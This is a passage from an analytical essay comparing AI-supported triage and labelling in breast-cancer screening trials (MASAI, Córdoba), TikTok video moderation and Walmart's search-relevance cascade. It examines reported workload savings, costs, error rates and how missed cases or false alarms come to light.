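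*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

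| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back, no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

(The interval-cancer counts follow from the reported rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.)

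Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers did not time the work, but at 50 readings an hour, a pace they assume elsewhere, radiologists would save about 970 hours. This estimate does not account for the price of the AI system.

The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI-supported reading, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase that large.

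Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of missed errors, because many of them were not visible at the previous screening. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. Suppose a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the control group were visible misses. If routing had increased those misses by half, the total would have risen by only about 12%, within the limit the trial allowed.

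The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early helps patients whose cancers would later have become dangerous, but leads to needless treatment for the others. Hernström and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the increase was mostly in small invasive tumours, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. However, the 80.5% in the table includes all the extra cancers as successes.

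The trial also does not show that routing led to the extra cancers being found. The two groups differed in the number of readers, but readers in the AI group also saw risk scores and marks on suspicious spots. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores, expecting this to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Auditors, by contrast, should work without seeing the scores.

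Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers, however, in the AI group (31) than in the control group (40). These cancers can be faint on a mammogram. The difference is within the margin of error. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the system gives these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support that explanation.

### Should anyone read the low-risk scans?

Lång and colleagues also broke down the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group by risk score. (The system failed to score 306 of them.)

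| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have done about 16,000 readings for this group, compared with 83,231 for the control group. This would have cut readings by 81% instead of 44%, but at least six of the 244 cancers would have been missed. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading low-risk scans for each cancer they found in them.

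Six is a minimum because it counts only what was found by a single reader who knew the model had rated the scan low-risk. In earlier studies of the same software version, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening, and the rest had scored lower. Some women report a lump when they come for screening, and the programme may call them back even if the scan looks normal. About a quarter of the call-backs among women whose scans had one reader came from such reports. A system that clears scans without a reader would need another way to act on these reports.

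A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this bolder design with the same product. Under the plan in its registration, people would read only scans that scored above 7 (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*). The trial enrolled 31,301 women and applied both the AI-based strategy and standard double reading to each (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*).

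Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists using the AI-based strategy read about a third of the scans. They found 15% more cancers and called back nearly 15% more women. The share of called-back women who had cancer held steady, so false alarms must also have risen by about 15%. In Sweden, where someone read every scan, false alarms hardly changed.

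In Córdoba, two radiologists read every scan that the AI-based strategy cleared, so the trial audited all the kept items. MASAI has no such audit. The Swedish researchers never ran the AI system on scans in the control group, so they can't tell what two readers would have found among the low-risk scans. The radiologists in Córdoba could still miss cancers, however, and the audit ends with the trial. A programme that adopted the strategy would save work by giving up the second set of readings, and would have to find its misses through interval cancers or by paying radiologists to read a sample of the cleared scans.

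### Short videos: what does a 79% saving include?

TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day to train the smaller models that moderate the platform and to estimate how common each kind of violation is. The routing rule described earlier uses two cut-offs on the probability that a video breaks a rule. The model labels a video "violation" above the upper cut-off and "no violation" below the lower one, and people label the videos in between.

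The developers searched for the pair of cut-offs that left the most videos to the model without making the finished labels worse than people's own. That is a modest standard, since human annotators had an F1 score of 0.73 on sexually suggestive videos. (F1 combines the share of flagged videos that are violations with the share of violations that get flagged, and 1 is perfect.) Based on the search, the model was expected to take 38% of these videos, but the reported saving after deployment was 27%. The developers don't explain the gap, but choosing the best of many cut-offs on one sample may have inflated the first figure.

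*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* puts the total cost saving at 25% to 79%. The calculation sets the price of a human label at 1 unit. A label from a model on the company's own hardware costs 0.068 units, and one from a commercial model costs 0.34 to 0.51. The reported savings match a calculation that charges for the model only on the videos it labels. For sexually suggestive content, that is 27% × (1 − 0.068), or 25%. But a router has to run a model on every video to get a probability, and charging for all of them gives lower figures:

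| Kind of violation | Human labour saved | Own hardware: reported | Own hardware: model runs on everything | Commercial model: reported | Commercial model: model runs on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive | 27% | 25% | 20% | 13–18% | a loss of 7–24% |
| Clickbait | 52% | 48% | 45% | 25–34% | 1–18% |
| Misleading promotion | 85% | 79% | 78% | 42–56% | 34–51% |

The correction is small with the company's own hardware, but with a commercial model it turns the saving on sexually suggestive videos into a loss. The commercial prices are projections, since the deployed system sends no user videos to outside companies. The true saving may lie between the two calculations, because the developers' most accurate system starts with a cheap classifier and passes only uncertain videos to a slower AI agent. On the daily volume, the classifier needs 11 hours of processor time and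 the agent needs 84. Neither calculation includes the 1 to 5 million human-labelled videos used to train the classifier for each kind of violation.

For subjective rules, the workflow resembles the Swedish one. Two people used to label each video, with a third to break ties, and the model now replaces one of the two. The developers give sexually suggestive content as an example of a subjective rule, but they illustrate the labour saving for it by counting videos that no person labels, so it is unclear which workflow produced the 27%.

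The published figures probably overstate the agent's accuracy, because about half the test videos were violations. On sexually suggestive content, the agent caught 67.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 8.6% of harmless videos, so 88% of its flags were right. In the data used to train the classifier, only about 10% of videos were violations. Among 1,000 videos with that mix, the agent would correctly flag about 68 and wrongly flag about 77, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. Strict cut-offs should raise that share, since the model then keeps only its most confident labels.

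Some of the errors occur because the model receives only 16 still frames and some text from each video, so it misses fast movements between frames and violations that exist only in the sound. The developers consider these cases rare. The model would naturally give a low violation probability when nothing in the frames looks wrong, so such a video could easily fall below the lower cut-off and never reach a person.

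Quality-assurance staff re-check a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as human labels. This serves as an audit, but the developers have not published the error rate it found. They did publish the agent's errors by language. In the weakest of the five largest language groups, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos, against 8.6% overall. The developers responded by collecting reference examples from all the regions the platform serves, and they want a broader audit before they let the model decide a larger share of videos.

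### Search results: a cascade without people

Walmart's search team uses a five-point scale, from "embarrassing" to "excellent", to rate how well each advertised product matches a shopper's search. Three trained annotators used to produce about 3,000 labels a day at $0.50 per label. The system that replaced this process, described in *AutoRelAnnotator* by Rokon, Desai and colleagues, has produced over 150 million labels since the third quarter of 2024.

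The replacement is a cascade of three models that the team had trained on 1.2 million labelled examples. A model that is not confident enough about an item passes it to a larger one. If the largest is also unsure, the three models vote, and no item goes to a person.

The reported 50% saving is in computing, compared with running the largest model on everything. A saving in human labour is harder to define, because the team would never have bought most of these labels from people. At 3,000 labels a day, annotators would have needed 50,000 days to label the 150 million items, at a cost of $75 million. The more useful gain is speed, since the typical wait for a batch fell from five days to between one and three hours.

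Accuracy on the test items was 89.1%, and it varied by stage:

| Who settles the label | Share of items | Right | Errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 74.5% | 91.2% | 66 |
| Middle model | 12.5% | 86.8% | 17 |
| Largest model | 5.9% | 84.5% | 9 |
| Vote of all three | 7.1% | 79.2% | 15 |

The small model is the most accurate source on the items it keeps, but those confident labels contain about six in ten of the errors. Confident labels also contained most of the errors in the fact-checking experiment.

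Rokon and colleagues mention sending items to people as a possible extension. If annotators labeled the items that now go to a vote and made no mistakes, accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, at roughly $2.40 per corrected label. For 150 million items, this would require over 10 million human labels, or about 3,500 days of work for the three annotators. Even then, the small model's errors would remain.

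Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the gold labels. Trained annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time on this task, so the cascade matches them about as often as they match one another. This comparison resembles the two-team comparison that Grossman and Cormack proposed for legal review. It shows that the cascade is about as good as the annotators, but not whether either makes systematic mistakes.

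The models were overconfident when they chose either end of the scale and underconfident when they chose the middle, so the team also fitted a separate rescaling curve for each label. Unlike a single rising curve, separate curves can change how items rank. They raised the cascade's accuracy from 88.5% to 89.1%, although the calibration error over all items got slightly worse, from 0.012 to 0.017.

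Two problems appeared in use. Small departures from the input format used in training cut accuracy by 10% to 15%. Rescaling curves also went out of date, which lowered accuracy without visible signs, so the team now refits them every quarter on 50,000 recent items. At the annotators' price, that many gold labels would cost $25,000 a quarter, a small fraction of the cost of labelling everything by hand. The same labels could be used to check the confident items regularly, but Rokon and colleagues give no accuracy figures by quarter.

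### Where do errors show up by themselves?

| System | What the model settles alone | What can reveal a missed case | What can reveal a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | nothing | a cancer diagnosed before the next screening | further tests after the call-back |
| Córdoba trial | about two-thirds of scans | two radiologists reading the same scan | further tests after the call-back |
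| Short videos | videos outside the two cut-offs | staff spot checks | spot checks and creators' appeals |
| Search advertising | everything | the company's own test labels | the company's own test labels |

Only breast screening has outside evidence about both kinds of mistake, and that evidence arrives late. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022 and the interval-cancer results came out in 2026, while AI software keeps changing. Lång and colleagues planned for this by storing the mammograms. Researchers can run a newer version of the system on them and compare its scores with what happened to each woman, without relabeling the scans. This can't show how radiologists would have reacted to the new scores.

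Appeals arrive faster but only catch harmless videos that were wrongly flagged, since creators have no reason to complain when their clickbait goes unnoticed. TikTok adds labels corrected on appeal to its training data, so appeals alone would teach the model to flag less, unless spot checks find enough missed violations to balance them. Appeals are also only loosely linked to particular labels. TikTok doesn't penalise videos based on the labelling model alone, so creators are usually appealing against the output of a smaller model trained on its labels.

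Without outside evidence, a mistake in the search labels could go completely unnoticed, because the team uses the cascade's labels both to train the ranking system and to evaluate it. If the cascade consistently overrates one kind of product, the ranking system can learn to favour that product and then score well for doing so. The tie-breaking rule already favours overrating, because the highest rating wins when all three models disagree. The team chose this rule deliberately, since it considers underrating a relevant advertisement the worse mistake. Shoppers' behaviour could in principle expose a problem, and the team does investigate when its production metrics fall, but it uses the cascade to label the suspect searches.
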